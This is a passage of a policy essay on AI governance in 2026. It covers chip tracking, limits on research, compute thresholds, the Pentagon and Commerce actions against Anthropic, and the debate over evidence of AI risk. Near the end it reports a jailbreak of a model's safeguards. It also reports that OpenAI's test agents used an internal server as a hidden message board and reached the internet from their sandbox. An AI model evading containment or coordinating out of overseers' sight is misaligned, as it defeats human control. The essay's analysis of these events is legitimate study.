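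The industry's public and private positions on whether tracking is possible seem to differ. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview with Representative Bill Foster, who said Nvidia's staff had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." The claim that tracking can't be done looks weak after Foster's account, although he is a cosponsor of the bill, nothing was in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

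The Chip Security Act is not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By November, negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defense bill, which almost always passes. Rehman expected the final text in December (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

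Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, argues that the bill is too lenient. The committee's version calls for "periodic" audits, and a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips. Random inspections would catch more smugglers, as random nuclear inspections do, but they would give inspectors more power to enter private buildings. A regular ping might be less intrusive, provided it reports only a location.

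### Limits on research and publication

The most far-reaching proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned for decades that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and ban some research. No government has adopted the treaty, and its drafters concede that the political will does not exist.

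The treaty would ban research that moves AI toward superintelligence, and also research that makes the agreement harder to verify. The second ban could cover a lot of research. If a university team that couldn't afford much compute found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual amount, its method would also help anyone trying to train a model without inspectors noticing, so the team might be breaking the treaty whatever it intended. Inspectors can count chips, but they can only find out about research like this by watching people, for instance by reading papers, interviewing researchers and encouraging colleagues to report one another.

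Researchers have long objected to this sort of control. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the physicist Dale Corson looked at proposals to keep American science from the Soviet Union. It concluded that in most fields open communication did more for national security than secrecy, because it helped American scientists stay ahead. President Reagan largely agreed. In 1985 he directed that basic research should stay unrestricted as far as possible and that the government should classify whatever it had to control. When OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019, AI researchers similarly complained that outsiders could no longer check the company's results. A ban would also restrict safety research, because work on how models reason can both help people control them and make them more capable.

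The treaty's supporters reply that no government can recall a published method, any more than it can recall a copied open-weight model, and that a method for building superintelligence on a few dozen chips would make every control on hardware useless. Governments have kept nuclear weapon designs secret for the same reason. But physicists in the 1940s could say fairly precisely which facts a bomb-maker needed, whereas nobody can yet say which AI papers lead to superintelligence. Officials would have to guess, and they would have good reason to ban too much.

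### Bernstein and the right to publish code

In the United States, such a ban would face First Amendment objections. The best-known case is *Bernstein v. United States*. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had invented, as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department treated encryption as a weapon and told him he needed an arms exporter's license. He sued in 1995 with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

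A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999, by two votes to one. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations, so publishing it is expression even though a computer can also run it. The license requirement was therefore a prior restraint, because it let officials stop speech before it happened. Courts accept prior restraints only with strict safeguards, such as short deadlines and quick review by a judge. The encryption rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and left Bernstein no way to challenge a refusal in court.

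The victory did not settle how far the First Amendment protects code. The appeals court withdrew the opinion later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its rules, the rehearing never took place, and the case ended in 2003 without a final ruling. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. But in 2001 a third court upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the government may regulate what code does as long as it isn't trying to suppress the ideas the code expresses.

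For AI, First Amendment protection probably weakens from papers to source code to model weights to training. A paper that describes a training method is ordinary scientific speech, so the treaty's ban on research would be hardest to defend there. There is also a good case for protecting source code written for other researchers. The case for model weights is more doubtful, because they are billions of numbers that no person can read, and the judges in *Bernstein* expressly did not rule on code that only machines can read. Training a model on ten thousand chips is mostly conduct, and a government could regulate it much as it regulates a chemical plant. Signing a treaty wouldn't remove these protections, since the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement can't override constitutional rights.

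American officials have backed away from controlling exports of AI model weights for now. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule formally abolished an export category for weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025.

### Function creep

Function creep happens when someone collects data for one purpose and later uses it for another. It needn't involve bad faith. Once a database exists, using it for something new takes almost no extra money or effort, and the people who would object may not know about it.

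The cloud rule shows how this can happen even before anyone collects data. President Obama declared the 2015 emergency to freeze the assets of foreign hackers. Trump used the same emergency in 2021 to order identity checks on cloud customers, and Biden added reports on AI training in 2023. Each step had some connection to the one before, and none needed a new law because presidents have renewed the emergency every year.

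Whether a monitoring scheme could go the same way depends on details of its design:

| Scheme | What the records show | Feature that permits other uses | Change that would limit them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 cloud rule | Names, payment details and connection logs of all customers | Two years of storage, within reach of other legal demands | Check only very large customers and delete the documents afterward |
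| Chip Security Act | Which chip is where, and when it is on | Software that can change after sale, and a clause that allows other methods | Forbid any function except location, and delete old readings |
| Draft treaty | Who is researching what | Officials' power to decide what counts as dangerous | Publish a short list of banned topics and let courts review it |

The Global Network Initiative worries most about stored customer data, because governments would demand it and hackers would try to steal it. The Commerce Department proposed limits on which employees and outsiders could see the records. But it only asked for comments on deleting Americans' data, when it could have required deletion in the rule.

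For chips, the connection to a server matters more than the data collected. A chip that responds to a trusted server and accepts software updates from the manufacturer already has most of what a remote off switch needs. Congress could prohibit that use, and Nvidia's warning would then apply mainly to the risk that a future Congress would lift the ban. The record of research seems the most dangerous of the three because it covers named people and their ideas, and because officials could expand it simply by calling another field dangerous.

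### How many people need watching?

The main reply to the surveillance objection is that frontier training needs so much rare hardware that governments can ignore almost everyone. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made this case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centers are hard to hide, governments can count chips and deny people access to them, and a handful of companies control the supply. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines that TSMC needs.

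The Commerce Department estimated that Biden's thresholds covered at most 15 companies, so a government could talk to all of them without knowing the name of any ordinary cloud customer.

Sastry and colleagues also warn that badly designed controls could invade privacy, harm the economy and concentrate power. The safeguards they propose include exempting small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing, and reviewing the thresholds regularly. The 2024 cloud rule would not meet that standard, because it covered proxy services and other products unrelated to AI. The November 2026 rule, at about 760 H100s, comes much closer. The draft treaty would put clusters of more than 16 H100s under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, which many universities and start-ups can afford.

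The low figure is deliberate, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If they needed half as much each year, a threshold meant to catch a particular dangerous ability would also have to halve each year. After five years it would have fallen from 760 chips to about 24 (a factor of 2⁵ = 32). Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that progress in algorithms and hardware makes compute controls less effective over time. A government can let the controls weaken, or it can lower the threshold until it is watching thousands of organizations. The claim that few people need watching is true today, but the treaty's supporters can't rely on it because they want controls to last for decades.

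### Checks that hide the computation

Some researchers think inspectors could confirm that a developer is following the rules without seeing its data or its model. Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a hash of the model's weights during training. The hash, a short code computed from the weights, reveals almost nothing about them but changes if anyone alters them.

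The developer would also keep a record of how it trained the model. An inspector would later pick a few hashes and ask the developer to show, on a computer that both sides trust, that the recorded training produces them. A developer that had secretly run a bigger or different training job would have hashes it couldn't explain. The inspector would learn whether the developer had followed the rules without taking away a copy of the model.

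In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues surveyed a wider range of options for monitoring data centers with thousands of advanced chips, and described six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on information from employees, for example through whistleblower programs. Cryptography was supposed to make this last kind of monitoring unnecessary. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually combine the approaches into a reliable system, but that most need major research first and all need protection against abuse.

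Even a perfect technical check would reveal when a training run took place, how big it was and who ran it. A company would pay well to know that a competitor had just begun its largest run ever, and a foreign intelligence service would like to know which building to target. Inspectors would also have to trust the chips, and a government or manufacturer that could forge the chips' signatures could frame a developer or hide its own violations.

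These methods were designed for governments and large companies that want to protect their models. They do much less for a journalist or dissident who rents a server and needs to keep their name secret. A digital credential could let such customers prove American citizenship without showing a name, and in 2024 Commerce asked whether privacy-protecting technology could replace ordinary identity checks. But Commerce said the records should be kept for two years so that police could trace accounts afterward, which they could not do if the accounts were anonymous.

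## The Pentagon and Commerce Department actions against Anthropic, 2026

None of the plans from 2024 and 2025 became law, but in 2026 American officials took similar steps under existing laws, without needing the president to declare an emergency. In March the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain as a security risk. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone.

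### The contract dispute and the ultimatum

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person making the decision. They allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. For about two years, the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

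In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on the use of its AI model, Claude, and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill people unsupervised, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it disagreed.

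On February 24, 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and did not say its models were unsafe. If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with military contractors or other agencies. Or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, but the government did not dispute it in court.

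The two threats are hard to reconcile. A product can be both essential and risky if the military depends on it and the supplier might withdraw it. But the obvious response is to secure the supply or find a replacement, and banning business with the supplier does neither.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

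Afterward, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal finding on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying, "I think we are very close here."

### Retaliation for speech, or a refused contract term

Because Hegseth had relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Its main constitutional claim was retaliation. The government can choose its suppliers, but the First Amendment bars it from punishing a company for its speech. A company making this claim has to show that its speech was protected, that officials harmed it, and that its speech was one reason they did.

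Civil-liberties groups immediately supported Anthropic in court. ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2026) asked the appeals court in Washington for permission to file a brief supporting early relief for the company. In California, FIRE, EFF, the Cato Institute, Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) backed Anthropic's request for a final ruling. That coalition includes a free-speech group (FIRE), a digital rights group (EFF), a libertarian think tank and a technology industry group, which usually want quite different things from AI policy. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, two of EFF's lawyers, Noble and McSherry (2026), summarized the argument that the Pentagon was punishing a company for publicly refusing to cooperate, and that every other company would learn to do as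 the government wished.

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on August 27. She relied mainly on what officials had written. Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." Hegseth attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology" in a post. Lin also relied on the government's concession that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. By that reasoning, accepting the Pentagon's terms on February 27 would not have removed the supposed danger.

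The government's technical case also narrowed during the lawsuit. Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that a model on the Pentagon's systems is a fixed copy that the company can't see into, change or shut down. The government then said its real worry was that Anthropic would "poison" a later version. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every version before using it, and nothing in the government's record explained why those tests would miss sabotage. Tests can miss problems in any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other "black box" systems.

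The D.C. Circuit appeals court disagreed about the cause. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the September 25 majority opinion at length. The opinion accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that "the nub of this dispute was contractual." Anthropic had advocated limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term.

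This argument from timing applies to Anthropic's two restrictions as much as to its speech, since both had been known for some time by February. What changed was that Anthropic refused a direct demand and did so publicly, and we can't tell from the dates whether the refusal or the publicity angered officials.

The scope of the boycott is better evidence that officials meant to punish Anthropic. A buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms can stop buying. Hegseth's post went much further. Under it, a company that sold boots to the Army could no longer have used Claude to answer customers' emails, a restriction that would not have protected any military computer. Lin held that Hegseth had no legal authority for this boycott, and the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the narrower formal exclusion. The Pentagon could therefore have had a lawful reason to drop Claude while officials also set out to punish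 Anthropic.

Anthropic told Lin that it stood to lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue from the punishment, and more than a hundred corporate customers asked what the designation meant for them. In another brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that such measures would discourage open debate among the people who know the technology best.

### Two statutes, two results

The law at issue in the California case dates from 2010 and deals with the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Before using it, the defense secretary must consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress. Pentagon rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth got his assessment from Michael, the contract negotiator, and the record didn't show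 which less intrusive measures anyone had considered. Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit the law's definition and that officials had skipped required steps.

The law at issue in Washington is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its list of dangers includes sabotage and malicious functions but ends with "or otherwise manipulate", and the law covers acts by any person. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade group CCIA, explains how much the decision depended on that phrase. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither reading requires a bad motive.

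On that reading, the case against Anthropic is that it trains each new version of Claude, and the training shapes what Claude will and won't do, so Claude might refuse a task that the Pentagon considers lawful and necessary. Keeping an old version forever wouldn't help, because the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

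Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that Congress meant hostile acts done by deception. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being officially declared a security threat. She relied on the statute alone and did not address the free-speech question.

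Henderson's reading seems the better one. Software licenses commonly restrict what customers may do, and the majority's definition could turn many of those restrictions into supply-chain risks. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the court used a dictionary definition when Congress's own words supported a different meaning. CCIA is less disinterested because it speaks for technology companies. But the majority was concerned with a real problem, since a model that refuses an order during a battle fails the soldiers relying on it even if its supplier meant well.

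The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with President Trump, makes this point most forcefully. It argues that a company can't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations," though its lawyer Joel Thayer agreed with Lin that national security can't end judicial review. The best answer to AFPI is that the Pentagon could always have stopped buying Claude. Amodei had offered to help with the switch, and Lin's injunction expressly let the Pentagon change suppliers by lawful means.

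The rulings on urgency may matter more to critics of emergency power than those on vocabulary. The 2018 law normally requires advance notice, but the Pentagon skipped it, saying the matter was urgent. The D.C. Circuit held that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic later saw the supporting documents, replied and lost. It also held that the Constitution allowed the Pentagon to exclude the company first and hear its objections afterward. Lin considered much the same events and found that the government had shown no urgency.

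The appeals court had signaled this deference early. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement during an active conflict.

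*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government has also appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

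### Eighteen days in June

During the lawsuits, other officials worked with Anthropic. In April the company briefed several agencies on its Mythos model, and Amodei held talks at the White House that the court record describes as "productive and constructive". The National Security Agency reportedly began using the model.

On June 10 Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties, and for the government to be able to block any model the tests showed to be unacceptably dangerous. On June 12 Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. By the company's account, the department ordered it to cut off all foreigners, in the United States or abroad, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners on its own staff.

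Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours. The government allowed partial access on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

### How an export rule could shut down a model

The government did not publish the order's legal basis. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein worked out the likely one within three days. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal framework "facially plausible", which carries some weight because he had filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. On his account, the order would have worked roughly like this:

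1. Commerce's licensing rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 cover "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item.
2. An export can happen without anything leaving the country. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If a French engineer on a work visa opens a controlled file in San Francisco, the law treats the file as having gone to France. The rule exempts permanent residents.
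3. Commerce can impose a license requirement on one company through an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that a particular export now needs a license. The letter takes effect immediately, and the public gets no chance to comment. Commerce had earlier used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.
4. The company must then stop the export or obtain a license.

Before June 2026, nobody had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The hard legal question is what Anthropic was exporting, and there are three possible answers.

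Model weights fit the law best, because they are a technology that someone could copy and take abroad. The Biden administration had put some weights on the control list, though the Trump administration dropped that rule. But people who use Fable through a website or an app never receive its weights, so a control on weights would apply only to staff who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein points out that those staff may be the researchers who could fix the problem, and that AI companies depend on foreign talent.

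Export controls apply less naturally to outputs, but the argument that they do is respectable. If a foreign user asks the model to help build software for a cyberattack, and the law already controls that kind of software, the answer might be "information necessary" to develop a controlled item, and sending it could be an unlicensed export. This theory covers only the dangerous answers. If Anthropic's filters reliably block them, no unlawful export occurs, and foreign users can keep using the model for other purposes.

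The third candidate is remote access, meaning any use of the running model from abroad or by a foreigner. Anthropic described the order as covering all such use, but this theory is the weakest because export controls have not traditionally applied when foreigners use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. Commerce's November 2026 rule on remote use of chips doesn't settle the question, because it licenses the shipment of the chips.

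Commerce would therefore probably have to defend a complete ban as a precaution, arguing that it couldn't allow harmless answers while the filters were failing to stop dangerous ones. The order's legality then depends on how badly the filters had failed, a technical question on which the two sides disagree.

### What the two sides say happened

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the government's account. He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown a way around Fable's safeguards, or jailbreak, that could make a cyber weapon operable. The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, had raised concerns with the White House. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, the company refused, and the government reluctantly issued the export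 order as a last resort.

Anthropic says a tester found a narrow bypass that revealed a handful of minor software flaws. The government had known about those flaws before Fable's release, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. The company disputed that this justified recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people," as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

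In both accounts, someone got past the safeguards. They differ on how serious the result was and whether it gave an attacker anything new. They also give different impressions of whether Anthropic refused a reasonable request or objected to an unreasonable one. Amazon's reported role makes the warning somewhat more credible, because Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. But it may still have overestimated the danger.

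The lifting of the controls doesn't show whether they were justified, because a government would lift them either if the company had repaired a grave flaw or if officials had realized that they had overreacted. Outsiders could judge between these accounts if they had the Commerce letter, the tester's report, and results from the same test on GPT-5.5. If publishing the bypass were unsafe, a confidential reviewer could examine the evidence instead.

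### The objections to the June order

The most basic complaint is that nobody outside the government knew what standard Anthropic had failed. Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary testing, which gave companies no indication that a jailbreak could lead to a recall. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless". A rival developer trying to avoid the same treatment could not have looked up how serious a bypass must be, who verifies it or how long the company has to fix it.

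Defenders of the order could reply that cyber threats develop faster than rules can be written, and that a detailed public standard might show attackers where to look. This justifies keeping the technique secret, but it doesn't explain why Commerce couldn't publish a general test, such as whether a bypass lets an unskilled person carry out an attack they couldn't carry out with existing tools.

EFF adds that the government singled out one company. Other models with similar hacking abilities faced no export controls, and their developers faced only the voluntary testing scheme. Rozenshtein likewise reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models. Hegseth celebrated the order online, writing of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic that "every passing day proves why that was the right move."

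The evidence that this was another act of revenge is much weaker than in the Pentagon case, although the suspicion is understandable. A different department acted, on a report from outside the government, and no official memo complaining about Anthropic's press coverage has become public. "Is informed" letters are also designed to go to particular companies. The unequal treatment would be reasonable if only Fable had failed the test, but damning if Anthropic is right that GPT-5.5 could do the same things.

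EFF's account of the danger isn't fully reliable. It mistakenly calls the Commerce letter an executive order, and its claim that finding and exploiting software flaws is "hardly a new feat" for a language model understates what Mythos did with Firefox, although older open models soon came close. EFF also sees the letter as a threat to free expression, like the encryption controls that Daniel Bernstein fought in the 1990s. The comparison is imperfect because Bernstein wanted to publish his code, whereas Anthropic keeps its weights private and sells a service.

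A more practical objection is that the order hurt security teams, which were using these models to find holes in their own software before criminals did. EFF cites an open letter in which leading cybersecurity experts and executives made this argument. For 18 days the controls kept many defenders from the best tools, while attackers could still use other companies' models or open-weight ones. A short interruption might have been worth it if the bypass was as dangerous as Sacks said, but if other models offered the same help, the order hindered defenders and did little to stop attackers.

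Allied governments were among those defenders. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling" because the same administration had been loosening controls on chip sales to China. Just Security contrasted the Commerce order with a national security memorandum that Trump had issued a week earlier, under which no company should be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on. The order made Anthropic disable Mythos for allied governments that were relying on it.

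In France, the presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight." Theodore Christakis, a specialist in international law, cautioned against reading the order as a weapon against Europe. The known facts support that caution, since the order applied to every foreign national and named no country, and Americans lost the models too. But Retailleau's point doesn't depend on hostility toward Europe. A French hospital that relied on Mythos to check its systems would have lost it just as suddenly even if the US government had not considered France.

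The order may also have given companies less reason to disclose risks. If a tester at another company found a similar bypass the following month, reporting it might lead the government to shut down the company's main product worldwide, whereas if the tester said nothing, perhaps nobody would ever find out. Anthropic had briefed officials on Mythos before releasing it more widely, and a partner had reportedly raised the alarm about Fable. Both kinds of openness are useful, and both now look riskier. This is a prediction, and no one has measured the effect. It also supports mandatory testing by outsiders, which Amodei had proposed, because companies couldn't then choose to stay quiet.

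### Did Anthropic bring the order on itself?

Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and added, "One reaps what one sows." Adam Thierer of R Street agreed that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington" by inviting far-reaching controls, but he called the order "a significant escalation in the politicization of AI."

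LeCun is partly right. In the terms of securitization theory, a speaker who persuades an audience that something threatens survival doesn't get to choose the exceptional measure that follows. Anthropic had told Washington for months that models like Mythos were dangerous, and had limited access to Mythos for that reason. An official who took those warnings seriously would be alarmed to hear that the safeguards on a similar model had failed.

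But Amodei had asked for third-party assessment and for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." As far as the public record shows, the June order provided neither. Calling for general safety rules is different from asking the government to shut down one company's models. LeCun's charge also doesn't apply to the Pentagon dispute, which began because Anthropic wouldn't let the military use its models for two purposes. It is hard to say what a cautious company should have said if the government objected to warnings about AI danger in February and treated them as a reason to shut down models in June.

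### Abuse of power, or a missing statute?

Some critics take these events as proof that officials will abuse exceptional powers over AI and should have fewer of them. Rozenshtein concludes that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must provide "meaningful standards and a defined process." These conclusions call for different laws, and the events alone don't establish either one.

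The evidence of abuse is fairly good for the Pentagon's actions but weak for the Commerce Department's June order. After reviewing the government's own records, Lin found that officials had punished a critic and come up with a security rationale afterward. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves that finding in dispute. No court appears to have ruled on whether the June order was lawful.

Both episodes also involve the same company and the same administration, which had quarreled publicly with each other, so they are weak evidence of how often another president would misuse such powers. That is little reassurance, because a law's safeguards matter most when the official using it has a grudge.

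The Pentagon litigation supports the case for a clear statute, because a few words chosen by Congress seem to have greatly affected the outcome. It comes close to a natural experiment, since Hegseth made one decision, based mostly on one memo, under two laws. Anthropic won under the law that required an "adversary" and subversion, while the Pentagon won under the one that used the terms "any person" and "manipulate." Different judges heard the cases, so the wording may not explain everything, but Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

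However, the narrower law did not stop Hegseth from acting. It required him to consider milder measures, and there is no evidence that he did. Its safeguards worked only because Anthropic could afford to sue and a judge was willing to scrutinize the national security claim. A smaller developer might have accepted the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on February 27.

A new statute could also make things worse. Commerce had to stretch export law to reach a hosted model, and that difficulty limits what officials can do. If Congress passed a broad shutdown power, an official could use it to punish a company without stretching the law. The risk of misuse under the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill that followed these events, therefore depends heavily on how it defines an emergency.

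A defensible statute would have to let officials act quickly, because if Sacks was right about the bypass, weeks of public comment would have been absurd. It could still require them to name the dangerous ability, apply the same test to every model that has it, and show their evidence to a judge in private. The private showing would also have to happen quickly, since Lin issued her first injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the whole Commerce order lasted 18 days.

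## The July 2026 containment failures and the dispute over evidence

Until the summer of 2026, many critics argued that the case for emergency powers over AI rested on forecasts, thought experiments and staged tests. Then, between July 21 and August 6, OpenAI, Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Meta disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or companies during tests.

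### The objection before the summer

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) ask how a forecaster could justify a figure such as a 10 percent chance of extinction to a skeptic. Extinction caused by AI has no close precedent, so a forecaster can't estimate its probability by counting similar past events, the way an insurer does with car accidents. Comparisons with the industrial revolution don't show whether people will lose control of a superintelligence.

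Another way is to work from a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid strike because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how much rarer larger ones are. Nobody has a comparable model for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and how governments respond to it.

The remaining evidence is personal judgment. In a tournament in late 2022, AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median forecaster at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts put it at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the forecasters put it at almost zero.

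Track records don't help much either, because the usual scoring rules barely penalize overestimating very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts before the more accurate forecaster was 95 percent likely to have the better score.

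Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such forecasts to restrict what people may do, for example by banning the release of open-weight models, because citizens are entitled to a reason that they can examine. They don't object to companies or academics using the forecasts. This is a good argument against writing a percentage into law, but it doesn't show that the danger is small, since nobody can be confident that a risk is negligible if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late.

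*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. oliviahelens disputes the label in *AI is Not Normal Technology* but summarizes the essay's advice to governments, which is to try to reduce uncertainty and make society resilient (able to withstand and recover from harm). According to this summary, drastic measures against superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. The essay still leaves room for regulation. A review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

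El Louadi (2025), who teaches at the University of Tunis, goes further in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that by November 2025 nobody had observed any step of the classic extinction scenario, in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, becomes superintelligent and then pursues lethal goals. In El Louadi's account, progress had followed smooth trends, human researchers had supplied every major new idea, and returns were diminishing. Spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

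The last comparison is weak because scores on a test capped at 100 percent have to rise more slowly as they approach the cap. El Louadi also admits that data up to 2025 can't rule out a later acceleration.

These writers raise three separate doubts:

1. Capability: current models may be unable to do anything catastrophic.
2. Loss of control: models may do only what people tell them to do, in which case the danger comes from misuse and ordinary mistakes.
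3. Remedy: even if the danger is real, emergency powers may not reduce it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. Agents could still install software through an internal server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents started using this server as a message board in May, during training, and then found a way to reach the internet through it. An internal team saw some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed the server. The security team rebuilt it without understanding what the agents had been doing, and testing then resumed.

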